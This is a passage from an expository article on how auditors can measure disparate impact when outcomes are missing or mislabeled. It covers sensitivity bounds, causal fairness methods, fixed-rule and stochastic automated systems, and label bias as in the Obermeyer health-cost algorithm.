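To choose a plausible epsilon, the researchers again removed the 20 items on the circumstances of the stop, refitted the risk model, and compared each person's new score with the original. The average difference was 0.7 percentage points, or 44% of the 1.7% rate at which frisks turned up weapons. When they allowed errors of that size, the gap remained above 7.5 points for both groups.

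This is a simpler benchmark than log 3, because it directly measures how much the scores change when important information is missing. But both models were trained only on frisked pedestrians, so they could overstate the risk of unfrisked ones by similar amounts, which the difference between their scores would not show.

Epsilon, the average error, would be about 3.3 points if officers could tell exactly who was armed and the auditor gave everyone a score of 1.7%. The benchmark of 0.7 is roughly a fifth of that. Officers cannot tell exactly who is armed, so this extreme case is unrealistic, but when an outcome is rare, an error of less than a point can be large relative to the scores.

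In their separate analysis of three sets of precincts, Jung and colleagues found the weakest results where non-White pedestrians accounted for 97% to 100% of stops. There, an epsilon of 0.7 points could reverse the sign of the gap or hide a gap roughly ten times the estimate. This is probably because epsilon averages the error over everyone stopped. If only 2% of them are White, an average error of 0.7 points could consist entirely of 35-point errors in the scores of White pedestrians. An auditor comparing a small group with a large one faces the same problem, and could reduce it by limiting the average error in each group separately.

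The upper end of that range also shows a weakness of the linear regression. The overall estimate was 15 points, and the estimates in the three sets of precincts were broadly similar, so a gap ten times as large would be about 150 points, even though two selection rates cannot differ by more than 100. This can happen because the bound applies to a regression coefficient, which can become very large when the true scores within each group are nearly equal and the slope's denominator approaches zero. If epsilon is large enough to make everyone's score within each group identical, the bound can be infinite.

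The regression also assumes the same slope for every group, which is wrong in the earlier lending example, where the lender treated only strong applicants unequally. Auditors can easily fit a more flexible regression, but Jung and colleagues note that this makes the effect of score errors harder to bound.

Although the study's title refers to human and machine decisions, Jung and colleagues apply the method only to police officers. They also discuss hiring tools based on large language models, which assess résumés and interviews much as human recruiters do. Because these tools' recommendations may not match valid estimates of how productive applicants would be, they expect that the tools could also produce large gaps at equal scores, but they do not test this.

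### Limits on every person's odds

Most older sensitivity models limit the error for each individual rather than the average error. Rosenbaum's model compares two people with the same recorded covariates and assumes that one's odds of receiving a treatment are at most Γ times the other's. If Γ = 1, their odds are equal and there is no hidden bias. The marginal sensitivity model, which Zhiqiang Tan introduced in 2006, instead compares a person's odds of treatment given the recorded covariates with the same person's odds given the hidden factor as well. It assumes that the ratio of the two odds lies between 1/Γ and Γ.

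Both models concern the odds of treatment, whereas an equal-score audit depends on errors in the chance of success. Jung and colleagues consider what an adapted version would look like. It would require

1/Γ ≤ [R_i/(1 − R_i)] / [R-hat_i/(1 − R-hat_i)] ≤ Γ

for every person i. In the example with a 5-point gap, a Γ of about 1.2 would be enough to erase it at a fixed slope. Near a score of one half, multiplying or dividing the odds by 1.2 moves the score by about 4.5 points. If the true scores of rejected people were that much higher in group 0 and that much lower in group 1, the difference in mean scores would double to 0.10.

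Jung and colleagues object that no reasonable Γ is likely to hold for everyone, because some people, perhaps very few, will have an estimated risk near zero and a true risk near one. Suppose that one pedestrian in 10,000 has an estimated risk of 2% and a true risk of 50%. The odds differ by a factor of 49, so Γ must be at least 49. The model then allows every other pedestrian with an estimated risk of 2% to have a true risk anywhere from 0.04% to 50%, and the resulting bounds are too wide to be useful. Yet that one pedestrian adds only 0.005 percentage points to the average error.

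This is a good reason to prefer an average limit when a few large errors are likely, but an average limit also allows the search to concentrate all the error on a few people, even if nobody could explain why their scores would be so wrong. The precincts with few White pedestrians show how much damage this can do. An auditor can combine the two kinds of limit, because the algorithm accepts a separate range for each person's true score, including one that allows the odds to differ by up to a fixed factor. This could rule out implausible individual errors without having to assume that the average error is small.

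Newer methods limit an average of squared differences, which also avoids the problem of a few extreme cases. Jung and colleagues report that these methods would not give tight bounds on the gap at equal scores. A bound is tight if some set of permitted true scores reaches it, so the range is no wider than the assumptions require.

### Cinelli and Hazlett's method, and E-values

Carlos Cinelli and Chad Hazlett developed another popular method, published in 2020, for linear regressions with an omitted variable. It uses two numbers, each a share of variation that remains after accounting for the recorded variables. In an audit, they would be the share of the remaining variation in group membership and the share of the remaining variation in selection that the omitted variable explains. Writing these shares as v_C and v_A, the largest possible bias is

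[SD(A) / SD(C)] × √[v_A × v_C / (1 − v_C)],

where each SD is the standard deviation of what the regression leaves unexplained. With a within-group standard deviation of 0.2 for the scores, the 5-point gap in the worked example would disappear if the omitted variable explained about 5% of each.

In this setting the omitted variable is the true score R. Cinelli and Hazlett's calculation adds R to the regression but keeps R-hat, whereas the auditor wants the gap after adjusting for R alone. The two regressions agree only if R-hat does not help predict selection once R and group are known. Jung and colleagues consider this implausible whenever decision makers give some factors too much weight, which is what audits for disparate impact are meant to detect.

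Their example is furtive movements, which officers treat as a stronger sign of a weapon than they are. Officers frisk many people who make such movements and seldom find anything, so the auditor's model gives these people a lower R-hat. Among pedestrians with the same true risk, those with a lower R-hat are therefore more likely to have made furtive movements and to have been frisked. Keeping R-hat in the regression causes a form of included-variable bias, because it adjusts for part of the officers' mistake.

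An auditor could avoid this by dropping R-hat and treating the entire true score as the omitted variable, but the method would then start from the raw gap and discard all the information in the records about who was likely to succeed. The objection therefore seems sound for audits of this kind, though it does not apply to Cinelli and Hazlett's original purpose, where researchers want to adjust for both the recorded variables and the missing one.

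An E-value, a measure common in medical research, is the smallest strength of association that an unrecorded factor would need with both the exposure and the outcome to explain away a result. It expresses strength as a risk ratio. If the observed ratio is RR, and RR is above 1, then

E-value = RR + √[RR × (RR − 1)].

Suppose that, at equal scores, a system selects 45% of one group and 40% of another. With group membership as the exposure and selection as the outcome, the ratio is 1.125 and the E-value is 1.125 + 0.375 = 1.5. An unrecorded factor could explain away the difference if it were 1.5 times as common in the favored group and made selection 1.5 times as likely, but a weaker one could not.

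An auditor should be careful with E-values, which Jung and colleagues do not discuss, because the calculation does not take into account whether the unrecorded factor is related to success. In the *Griggs* model, the company promotes 35% of White employees and 15% of Black employees, which gives an E-value of about 4.1. The diploma fully explains that difference but does not justify it, because it is unrelated to success. A limit on score error avoids this problem, since a factor unrelated to success leaves the true score unchanged.

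### Sensitivity models for causal fairness

Some fairness researchers use causal graphs instead of a prognostic score. These diagrams show which variables affect which others, and the researchers use them to study whether group membership changes a decision and by what route. Unrecorded factors can undermine these conclusions too, because a common cause missing from the graph can make an unfair system look fair.

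Kilbertus (2021), in *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning*, developed two tools for measuring this vulnerability in counterfactual fairness, which requires that a person receive the same prediction they would have received as a member of another group. One tool tries a grid of possible confounding strengths, and the other uses optimization. He applied them to data on law students and to a survey of staff in Britain's National Health Service.

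Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2023), in *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, bound three components of the difference between groups. In their example of prison sentences, the direct effect is the part that comes from race itself. The indirect effect passes through intermediate variables such as a defendant's criminal history, which may reflect earlier discrimination. The spurious effect covers associations that race did not cause. Earlier work by Kilbertus and others allowed for hidden factors only between covariates, while this method also allows for hidden factors linking race to criminal history or to the sentence.

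To limit those factors, Schröder and colleagues adopt a generalized version of the marginal sensitivity model from earlier work by Frauen and others. It compares how common a hidden trait is among actual members of a group with how common it would be if someone could assign group membership from outside. Suppose half the people with certain recorded covariates belong to the group. With Γ = 2, the trait can be between two-thirds and four-thirds as common among actual members as it would be under assigned membership. A larger Γ allows greater differences. The resulting bounds on the three effects are tight.

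In simulated data with known effects, the bounds contained the true values as long as Γ was large enough, while estimates that ignored hidden factors were wrong. Schröder and colleagues also trained prediction models to keep the worst-case effects close to zero. In one simulation, the bounds on the direct effect were 0.06 and 0.14 for an ordinary model, 0.05 and 0.06 for a model trained for fairness without allowing for hidden factors, and 0.00 and 0.01 for their model. The improvement over the simpler fair model is less certain than it looks, because that model's results varied by about 0.05 across the five training runs.

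They then predicted sentences for drug offenders in a US survey of prison inmates. The ordinary model predicted much longer sentences for non-White offenders than for White ones, while the new model predicted similar sentences for both. Nobody knows the true causal effects in the survey, so the example shows how the method changes predictions but cannot confirm that the bounds are correct.

Unlike the prognostic score, these bounds do not require knowing how rejected people would have fared, which is a considerable advantage. But the auditor must accept a causal graph and the idea that race can have a causal effect. The effect being bounded also differs from the like-for-like gap. A large indirect effect through criminal history could be justified or unjustified, depending on how well that history predicts whatever the decision is meant to achieve.

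For credit audits, *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (Kareem and Çeliktaş, 2026) proposes that the lender declare that judgment in advance. The lender publishes its causal graph and marks each route from a protected characteristic to the decision as permitted or forbidden. The "Causal Harm Rate" is the share of applicants whose decision would change if their group changed and the effect passed only along forbidden routes.

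One study tests for hidden factors by adding a simulated yes-or-no factor at four strengths, from 0 to 1.5, then refitting the model and recalculating the harm rate each time. A hidden factor with a different structure could have a larger effect, so the lowest result is not a true worst case. The main test used 10,000 artificial loan applicants whose overall characteristics matched figures from the Palestine Monetary Authority. When the researchers built direct discrimination against women into the data, the harm rate was 43%. With the hidden factor at its greatest strength, the lower end of the confidence interval was about 21%, above the study's compliance threshold of 5%. On a standard German dataset of 1,000 borrowers, the harm rate for the direct route was 20%, and the lower end of the interval never fell below 17%.

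The harm rate depends heavily on which routes are declared permitted. In one version of the artificial data, the system approved 32.1% of men and 25.5% of women, yet the harm rate was zero because gender affected decisions only through credit scores and debt, which were declared permitted. Duke Power could likewise have declared the diploma permitted. An auditor using a prognostic score would instead test whether the credit score or the diploma predicts success well enough to justify its weight.

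Mistakes in the causal graph can matter more than hidden factors. When Kareem and Çeliktaş left the direct path from gender to the decision out of the graph, the measured harm rate fell from 43% to 1.2%, and the audit missed discrimination that they had deliberately introduced. Varying the strength of a hidden factor does not protect against this error.

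## When the system's decision is computed from the audit's own covariates

An automated system acts only on its inputs, and an auditor may have all of them, whereas police officers and teachers act partly on impressions that nobody writes down. That removes one source of error in the prognostic score but introduces others. Which errors matter depends on whether the auditor has all the inputs, whether a human makes the final decision, and whether the same inputs always lead to the same result.

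### A fixed rule with every input on record

The Public Safety Assessment, which advised judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, on releasing people awaiting trial, is a fixed rule with published weights. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2021) describes one of its outputs, a flag for the risk of a new violent crime. A violent current charge adds 2 points, or 3 if the defendant is 20 or younger. A pending charge and an earlier conviction add 1 point each, and earlier violent convictions add 1 or 2 more. The tool raises the flag at 4 points. A 30-year-old with a violent charge, a pending charge and an earlier conviction for theft therefore gets the flag, while an otherwise identical defendant without the pending charge never does.

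If the auditor's covariates Z include all the system inputs X, ignorability holds by construction. People with the same Z all receive the same decision, so the decision adds no information about them. Overlap fails for the same reason. Even a field experiment in Dane County did not create overlap. It randomized whether the judge saw the assessment in each of 1,891 cases, but the assessment was the same either way, so no defendant had any chance of a different flag.

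When a lender uses a fixed rule, an auditor therefore has to score every rejected applicant from the records of approved ones. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) calls this "reject inference by extrapolation". *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) also fills in missing outcomes with a prediction model.

Ben-Michael and colleagues point out that many models fit the observed data equally well but predict different outcomes for everyone else. In one of their examples, a rule takes an action only when two yes-or-no conditions both hold. A lending version would approve only applicants who have a steady job and no past default. If 90% of those approved repay, both of the following models fit the records perfectly. In both, each condition adds a fixed amount to the chance of repaying.

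| Applicant | Decision | Score in model 1 | Score in model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady job, no past default | Approved | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| No past default only | Rejected | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Steady job only | Rejected | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Neither | Rejected | 0.6 | 0.1 |

More data on approved applicants would not help the auditor choose between these models. In practice the choice often depends on the type of model. A logistic regression continues its slope below the cutoff. Decision trees, which both New York teams used, give people outside the range of the data the same prediction as the nearest people inside it.

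That flat prediction can create a gap between groups. Suppose a lender approves everyone with a credit score of at least 580, and approved applicants with scores between 580 and 599 repay 70% of the time. A tree model that uses only the credit score might assign R-hat = 0.7 to these applicants and to everyone below 580. If each group has 100 approved applicants with R-hat = 0.7, but group 0 has 100 rejected applicants and group 1 has 300, the approval rates at that value are 50% and 25%. The auditor reports a 25-point gap, although the lender applied the same cutoff to everyone and the rejected applicants may well have been worse risks.

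### What the two bounds do with selection rates of 0 and 1

The binary-factor bound doesn't cover this error. Its equations start from each cell's selection rate and the success rate among its selected members, but under a fixed rule every selection rate is 1 or 0.

Where the rate is 1, the only solution to the equations is that the system selects everyone, whether or not they have the hidden factor. The factor is then exactly as common among selected people as in the whole cell, and the average score does not change. This is correct, because no outcomes are missing.

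Where the rate is 0, the system selects nobody with or without the factor. Bayes' rule then requires dividing zero by zero, and the success rate among selected people does not exist because there are none. A fitted selection model may still return a rate such as 0.001, which lets the calculation run. As the rate approaches zero, the share of selected people who have the factor approaches

q × e^α / (1 − q + q × e^α).

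With a prevalence q of 0.5 and an effect α of log 3, that share is 0.75. If the extrapolated success rate is 0.6 and the factor also triples the odds of success, the chances of success are 0.40 without the factor and 0.67 with it, which average 0.53 across the cell. The score falls by about 7 points, and no other prevalence moves it much further. If the true chance is 0.3, the calculated score stays well above it because the calculation starts from the extrapolated 0.6.

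Every input is on record, so no unrecorded factor can affect selection, and the correct value of α is zero. Using that value is even less helpful, because the equations then leave the extrapolated average score in every cell unchanged, with no allowance for the extrapolation being wrong.

The average-error bound of Jung and colleagues can cover this error, because it allows for errors in rejected people's scores whatever their cause. In the credit-score example, if the 400 rejected applicants really have a 50% chance of repaying, their scores are each off by 20 points. Averaged over all 600 people at that score, the error is about 13 points, and an epsilon at least that large would allow for it.

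Choosing epsilon is harder here than for the police data, where the benchmark compared scores from two fitted models. Under a fixed rule, both models would extrapolate into the same empty region and might produce the same errors.

A smoothness assumption gives a better starting point. Ben-Michael and colleagues assume that the expected outcome changes by at most a fixed amount, λ, between adjacent values of a covariate. The range of possible outcomes is then narrow just past the cutoff and widens with distance. In an artificial example with the correct λ, the ranges were narrow enough to show which action was better at the six levels nearest the cutoff, but not at the four furthest away.

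An auditor can convert such an assumption into an epsilon. Suppose 70% of applicants at the cutoff repay, and the chance of repayment changes by at most 0.2 percentage points for each point of credit score. Someone 50 points below the cutoff then has a chance between 60% and 80%. If rejected applicants are 40% of all applicants and are 50 points below the cutoff on average, a flat prediction of 70% is off by at most 10 percentage points on average among them. The average error across all applicants is then at most 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.04, if the predictions for approved applicants are accurate.

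The auditor could also give each person a separate range, to allow larger errors further from the cutoff. However, the algorithm requires that neither end of the range fall as the estimated score rises. If estimated scores fall with distance below the cutoff, the lower end of a smoothness range meets this condition but the upper end does not. The auditor could replace the upper end with a flat ceiling by assuming that nobody below the cutoff is a better risk than the people at it.

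All of this depends on λ, which the auditor can check only above the cutoff. Repayment might fall much faster below the cutoff, and the lender may have chosen it for that reason.

### Inputs the auditor cannot see

The Dane County tool also recommends either cash bail or a signature bond, which requires no money up front. For most defendants, the recommendation depends on two scores, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new crime. But the tool recommends cash bail for defendants who were extradited, whatever their scores.

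An auditor without the extradition field would see defendants with the same scores and different recommendations. The missing field determined which recommendation each of these defendants received, so none of them could have received the other, even though the data would appear to show overlap.

If two people have identical records but different decisions, either an input is missing from the records, the operator changed the rule during the period, or the system's output is partly random. Finding no such pairs is weaker evidence that none of these is true, because few people have an exact match in a file with dozens of covariates.

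A limit such as "at most triples the odds", which the New York teams based on how people weigh evidence, has no basis here. A program can reject everyone with a certain entry in one field, which makes that field's effect on the odds of selection infinite.

Consider again the cell in which the system selects 30% of people and 60% of them succeed. When the hidden factor triples the odds of both selection and success and half the people have it, the average chance of success among the rejected is 0.53. If the factor instead multiplies the odds of selection by ten, that average is 0.47. If the factor decides selection outright, every selected person has it and no rejected person does. The equations then reduce to

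odds of success if rejected = (odds of success if selected) / e^δ.

Selected people have odds of success of 1.5. If the factor triples the odds of success, rejected people have odds of 0.5, which is a chance of 0.33. The estimate of 0.6 is then 27 points too high for them, compared with 7 points under the usual limit. No other combination of prevalence and effect on selection gives rejected people a lower chance of success for the same δ.

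Audits of automated systems could therefore leave the effect on selection unlimited and argue only about δ. The auditor then has to say how many times higher the odds of success might be for selected people than for rejected people with the same visible records. In the earlier bank-balance example, where the true ratio was six, a limit of three would have put the rejected borrowers' chance of success at no lower than 75%, missing the true figure of 60%.

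If the auditor can get a list of the system's inputs but not their values, they may be able to estimate from other data how strongly the missing inputs predict repayment. An input that does not predict repayment has a δ of zero, and any gap it causes is genuine.

The average-error bound does not involve the odds of selection, so its logic still holds when the system uses hidden inputs, but those inputs can make the necessary epsilon large. In the bank-balance example, the scores of 40 rejected applicants in group 0 and 70 in group 1 were 30 points too high, an average error of 16.5 points across all 200 people. An auditor who allowed for an average error of only a few points would still have reported a disparity that did not exist.

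### A human decides with AI advice

Judges in Dane County could ignore the tool's advice, so the decision under audit is the judge's. Anything the judge saw in the courtroom but did not record is again an unmeasured confounder. The tool's advice is measured if the court keeps a copy of it.

Human discretion also helps the auditor. When a judge sometimes departs from the algorithm's advice, the auditor can observe outcomes for people whom the algorithm alone would have turned down. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) uses such outcomes to test whether an algorithm could be replaced by a better one. The test allows the human to have had information that the algorithm lacked, and it puts no limit on what the missing outcomes might be.

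Their test assumes that the existing algorithm's recommendation would have proved right wherever the outcome is missing, which is the assumption that most favors that algorithm. If an alternative still makes fewer mistakes in both groups without widening the gap in selection rates, it does so whatever the missing outcomes are.

Suppose, for example, that an algorithm advises against releasing defendants with a certain kind of record. Judges release 60% of them anyway, and 90% of those released do not reoffend. Even if every detained defendant would have reoffended, 0.6 × 0.9 = 54% of the whole group would not have. Advice to release them all would therefore have been right more often than advice to detain them all. If the judges had always followed the algorithm, the share who would not reoffend could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, and the auditor could conclude nothing. Liu and colleagues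 exclude such cases by requiring some recorded successes and some recorded failures for every combination of inputs.

This test concerns the third step of a disparate-impact claim, the search for a less discriminatory alternative, and does not measure the like-for-like gap. But it shows how much an auditor can learn from a moderate number of human overrides without assuming ignorability.

Rare overrides are less informative because the human presumably had a reason for each one. Suppose that loan officers approve 50 of 1,000 applicants whom the AI system would have rejected, and 80% of the 50 repay. If the officers approved exactly those applicants with some trait that triples the odds of repayment, only about 57% of the other 950 would have repaid if approved.

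An auditor cannot avoid these problems by examining only the AI's advice. *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess, 2021) models a person who starts with a mistaken belief about how two groups differ and then sees a machine prediction. A prediction that leaves out group membership corrects the person's belief about the overall average but not about the difference between groups.

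Suppose a recruiter believes that women score 20 points lower than men on a skills test, when the true difference is 5 points. With plenty of training data, this model would give the following results.

| Who decides | Prediction ignores gender | Prediction includes gender |
|---|---|---|
| The machine alone | No gap | 5-point gap |
| The recruiter, after seeing the prediction | 20-point gap | 5-point gap |

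Leaving gender out removes the gap from the machine's predictions but leaves the recruiter's full bias in the final judgments, so an auditor who checked only the machine would approve the more harmful version.

Gillis and colleagues also ran a laboratory experiment in which participants estimated how well people had done on a mathematics test. Participants saw each test-taker's age, gender and education, along with the average score of similar people. When that average combined men and women, participants rated women lower than men on average, although women had done better. When the average included only people of the test-taker's gender, the difference in ratings was indistinguishable from zero.

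Participants seemed to misjudge how education and age related to ability for each gender, rather than mark a woman down compared with a man of the same age and education, so the mechanism was not quite the one in the model. The results were preliminary and came from a single guessing task, so they do not show how loan officers or judges would respond. But they give an auditor reason to measure the gap in final decisions as well as the gap in the advice.

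### Outputs that vary from run to run

Language models usually generate text by random sampling, so a hiring tool built on one may recommend a candidate in one run and reject them in the next. Let π be a person's chance of selection given the system inputs. An auditor who can run the system repeatedly on the original inputs can estimate π as the share of runs that select the person. With 100 runs, an estimate of 20% has a standard error of 4 percentage points.

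This randomness solves both earlier problems. Anyone whose π is strictly between 0 and 1 could have received either decision, so overlap holds. Among people with the same π, only chance determines whom the system selects, so selection carries no further information about the outcome. This remains true even if the auditor never sees some of the inputs, as long as the repeated runs use them.

The auditor can then correct for the missing outcomes by giving each selected person a weight of 1/π. The estimated success rate for all n people is

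(1/n) Σ A_i × Y_i / π_i.

Suppose 500 candidates have π = 0.8 and a 90% chance of success, and another 500 have π = 0.2 and a 50% chance. The system selects about 400 from the first set, of whom 360 succeed, and 100 from the second, of whom 50 succeed. The success rate among selected people is 82%. The weighted calculation gives 360/0.8 + 50/0.2 = 700 successes among 1,000 candidates, or 70%, which is the correct rate for all candidates.

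The same weights let the auditor fit a prognostic score that describes all candidates instead of only the selected ones. Ben-Michael and colleagues note that they could have used this kind of weighting if the Dane County tool had been random. The auditor can also measure the gap using π in place of the actual decision, which removes the noise from a single run.

The method requires the exact version of the model, the prompt and the settings that produced the original decisions. It also fails for people whom the system almost never selects. A candidate selected at π = 0.01 counts as 100 people, so a few such candidates can dominate the result. There is also about a 37% chance that the system never selects such a candidate in 100 runs. Liu and colleagues likewise need strict overlap, which keeps these chances away from zero, to recover a single answer instead of a range.

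Many operators will not want their decisions to vary. They can turn off the sampling, or average the scores from several runs and apply a cutoff. Either step brings the system close to a fixed rule. Liu and colleagues show mathematically that, under their conditions, if an algorithm leaves some people's selection to chance, another algorithm can always improve accuracy for one group, or reduce the disparity between groups, without making anything else worse. But missing outcomes are hardest to recover under a fixed rule.

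### Adjusting for the system's own score

An AI system often produces its own estimate of a person's chance of success, which an auditor might use as the prognostic score. If the system selects everyone above a single cutoff and nobody below it, the audit will always find a gap of zero between the groups at every score, because people with the same score get the same decision whichever group they belong to.

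This is true however good or bad the score is. A lender could calculate it from the applicant's neighborhood alone and still pass, for the same reason that adjusting for the diploma hid the disparity in *Griggs*. The comparison can show whether the operator used different cutoffs for different groups or let staff make exceptions for one of them, but not whether the score itself is fair.

The auditor could instead train a new score on the same inputs and repayment records. If the new model learns the same thing as the old one, it will rank people in the same order. Everyone with a given new score is then on the same side of the old cutoff, so the gap is zero again.

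A new score is useful only where it can differ from the system's score. The two might differ because the system is out of date, because its developer trained it to predict profit instead of repayment, or because only the new score uses group membership. Suppose the approval cutoff is 0.7, and applicants in group 1 are 10 percentage points more likely to repay than their system scores imply, while the scores for group 0 are accurate. A new model that includes group membership can learn this from approved applicants and raise group 1's scores by that amount.

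At R-hat = 0.75, applicants in group 0 have a system score of 0.75 and get loans, while those in group 1 have a system score of 0.65 and do not. The gap in approval rates at that value of R-hat is therefore 100 percentage points. This result depends on assuming that the 10-point correction also holds below the cutoff, where nobody has a repayment record.

If the new model leaves out group membership and the groups are equally common at every score, the model adds 5 points to everyone's score. People stay in the same order as under the system, so the auditor finds no gap. Leaving race out of the score barely changed the police results, but in an audit of an automated system it can hide the entire disparity.

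Even a model that includes group membership will share any error that comes from the data both models use. If the inputs barely distinguish good risks from bad ones in group 1, neither model can distinguish them well. Comparing the two models is therefore a poor way to choose epsilon, since they may differ little because they make the same mistakes.

### A straight line through a cutoff

An audit can also report a gap where there is none, even with perfect scores. Suppose the groups are the same size and the system selects everyone who scores at least 0.5. Half of group 1 scores 0.1 and half scores 0.5. Half of group 0 scores 0.5 and half scores 0.7. People with equal scores receive equal decisions, because everyone who scores 0.5 is selected in both groups.

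The linear regression that Jung and colleagues use gives a different answer. Selection rates are 100% in group 0 and 50% in group 1, and mean scores are 0.6 and 0.3. Within group 1, the covariance of selection and score is 0.10, and within group 0 it is zero because the system selects everyone. The variances of the scores are 0.04 in group 1 and 0.01 in group 0. The common slope is therefore

(0.10 + 0) / (0.04 + 0.01) = 2,

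and the gap is

(1.0 − 0.5) − 2 × (0.6 − 0.3) = −0.10.

The regression estimate puts group 0's probability of selection 10 percentage points below group 1's at the same score. The slope of 2 comes entirely from group 1, where selection rises from 0% to 100% between 0.1 and 0.5. The fitted line keeps rising between 0.5 and 0.7, but selection is already at 100% and cannot rise further. The regression counts this shortfall as a group difference.

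The error can go in either direction. If group 1's scores are 0.3 and 0.5 and group 0's are 0.5 and 0.9, the same rule produces a slope of 1 and an apparent gap of 20 points against group 1. When epsilon is small, the average-error bound does not cover this error, because it starts from the regression's estimate and allows only for errors in the scores. Jung and colleagues tested the regression on artificial data in which the chance of a frisk changed smoothly with the recorded characteristics, so their reassuring results do not extend to a strict cutoff.

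Logistic regression fails differently when a score completely separates selected from rejected people, a condition called perfect separation. The fit keeps improving as the slope grows, so no finite slope is best. In the first example, if the slope is a large number k and group 1's intercept is −0.3k, the log-odds of selection in group 1 are −0.2k at a score of 0.1 and +0.2k at 0.5, so the predicted probabilities match the decisions almost exactly.

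Group 0's intercept can be −0.4k, −0.3k or 0, and in each case the fitted chance of selection approaches 100% at both of the group's scores as k grows. The first value implies a bias against group 0, the second no bias, and the third a bias against group 1, yet all three fit perfectly in the limit. Software will either stop at an arbitrary point, often with a very large standard error, or add a penalty for large coefficients, which then determines the estimated bias.

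Sorting people into bins by score avoids both failures in this example. At 0.5, the only score the groups share, the selection rates are equal, so the gap is zero. The auditor should leave out bins that contain only one group and report how many people this excludes, which here is half of each group.

A bin that straddles the cutoff can still mislead, as in the earlier example of a bank with a 97% cutoff. Placing a bin boundary at the cutoff would solve this if the auditor's score and the system's score were the same, but then the comparison would be circular.

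A better approach is to compare outcomes near the cutoff instead of decisions. The auditor takes approved applicants who scored just above the cutoff and compares how often each group repays. If 70% of these borrowers repay in group 0 and 80% in group 1, applicants in group 1 need a higher chance of repayment to be approved. Applicants just below the cutoff probably resemble those just above it, so the system is rejecting people in group 1 with nearly an 80% chance of repaying while approving people in group 0 with a 70% chance.

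This comparison uses recorded outcomes and requires only a short extrapolation. It avoids inframarginality because it leaves out the very strong applicants who can raise one group's average repayment rate. With 200 borrowers near the cutoff in each group, the 10-point difference would have a standard error of about 4 points, so a lender needs a fairly large number of marginal loans. The result applies only to people near the cutoff, and it depends on the recorded outcome meaning the same thing in both groups.

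## When the recorded outcome is a poor measure of merit or need

A prognostic score predicts whatever outcome was recorded as success. If managers give equally good employees different reviews depending on the employees' race, even a perfect prediction of those reviews is a biased measure of merit. Researchers call this problem label bias. Unlike the problem of missing outcomes, it can arise even when the auditor has an outcome for everyone.

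### Why the sensitivity bounds do not cover it

Let M be the chance of success that ought to count, such as the chance that an applicant would do a job well. Let R be the chance of success as the records define it, such as the chance of a good performance review. Suppose a system selects people in group 0 with probability M and people in group 1 with probability M − 0.10, so the true gap at equal M is 10 percentage points against group 1. Suppose also that reviews understate merit in group 1 by 10 points, so R = M in group 0 and R = M − 0.10 in group 1.

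An auditor who compares people with R = 0.6 finds that the system selects 60% of them in each group and reports no gap. But the people in group 1 have a real chance of 0.7, and the system selects 70% of people with that chance in group 0. In general, if selection rises in a straight line with the score,

measured gap against group 1 = true gap − slope × understatement.

With a slope of 1, a 10-point understatement hides a 10-point gap. If the system had instead selected everyone with probability M, the same audit would have shown a 10-point gap in favor of group 1. For burdens such as frisks, the equivalent error is an outcome that overstates one group's risk, which makes harsher treatment of that group look justified.

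Neither family of bounds allows for this, because both treat the recorded outcomes as correct. The binary-factor model keeps the success rate of selected people at its recorded value and revises only the forecasts for rejected people. The average-error bound requires the true scores of each group's selected members to have the same average as their estimated scores, and that average matches the recorded success rate. In the example, the real merit of selected people in group 1 is 10 points above the recorded rate, so the search excludes the true scores however large epsilon is.

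An auditor can allow for this by adding an assumed understatement to one group's scores before running either analysis, and repeating this for several values. In the earlier example, with a 5-point gap against group 1 and a slope of 1, the gap would grow to 10 points if the outcome understated group 1's merit by 5 points, and disappear if the outcome overstated it by 5. The audit data cannot show which assumption is right, so the auditor needs outside evidence about how the outcome came to be recorded.

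### Exams graded by outsiders

Souto-Maior and Shroff chose their outcome with this problem in mind. The College Board, not the student's teacher, writes and grades Advanced Placement exams. Computers mark the multiple-choice questions, which account for about half to two-thirds of the score, and trained college faculty and high school teachers mark the written answers. The researchers chose mathematics partly because grading it involves less judgment than grading other subjects. They concede that names on the answer booklets could still reveal something about a student's identity.

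Souto-Maior and Shroff acknowledge that unequal teaching could make Black students' scores too low, and outside grading does not correct for this. Suppose unequal teaching lowers Black students' odds of passing by a fifth, turning a 50% chance into 44%. If the scores reflect all of that loss, the study's slope implies that Black students' odds of enrolling are about 0.58 times those of equally prepared White students, instead of 0.70.

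The researchers argue that such an error would not change their policy conclusion. Their defense against this particular bias is sound because it depends only on the direction of the error.

Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, describes an admissions program at St. George's Medical School that learned from past admissions decisions to screen out women and racial minorities. An auditor who used those decisions as the outcome would have been comparing the program with the same biased decisions it had learned from. Coston also cites a British welfare agency that wanted to detect fraud but used any inaccuracy in a claim as its outcome, including honest mistakes.

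### A health-care algorithm that predicted cost

The best-known case of label bias is a commercial algorithm that helped US hospitals choose patients with complex health needs for a program of extra care, which offered dedicated nurses and additional primary care appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied it in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. The algorithm predicted each patient's total medical costs from the previous year's insurance claims, without using race.

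Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for enrollment if they scored above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 26.3% more active chronic conditions than White patients, an average of 4.8 compared with 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anemia than White patients with the same score.

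Black and White patients with similar algorithm scores went on to have similar costs. In the top 5% of scores, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But the scores understated Black patients' needs because hospitals and insurers spent less on them than on equally ill White patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, the difference was $1,801 per year. Likely reasons include barriers to getting care and mistrust of doctors.

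An auditor who used cost as the outcome would have found almost no gap between groups at equal scores. A sensitivity bound would not have helped, because the hospital had cost records for patients whether or not they entered the program. The auditor would have had to measure health directly to find the disparity.

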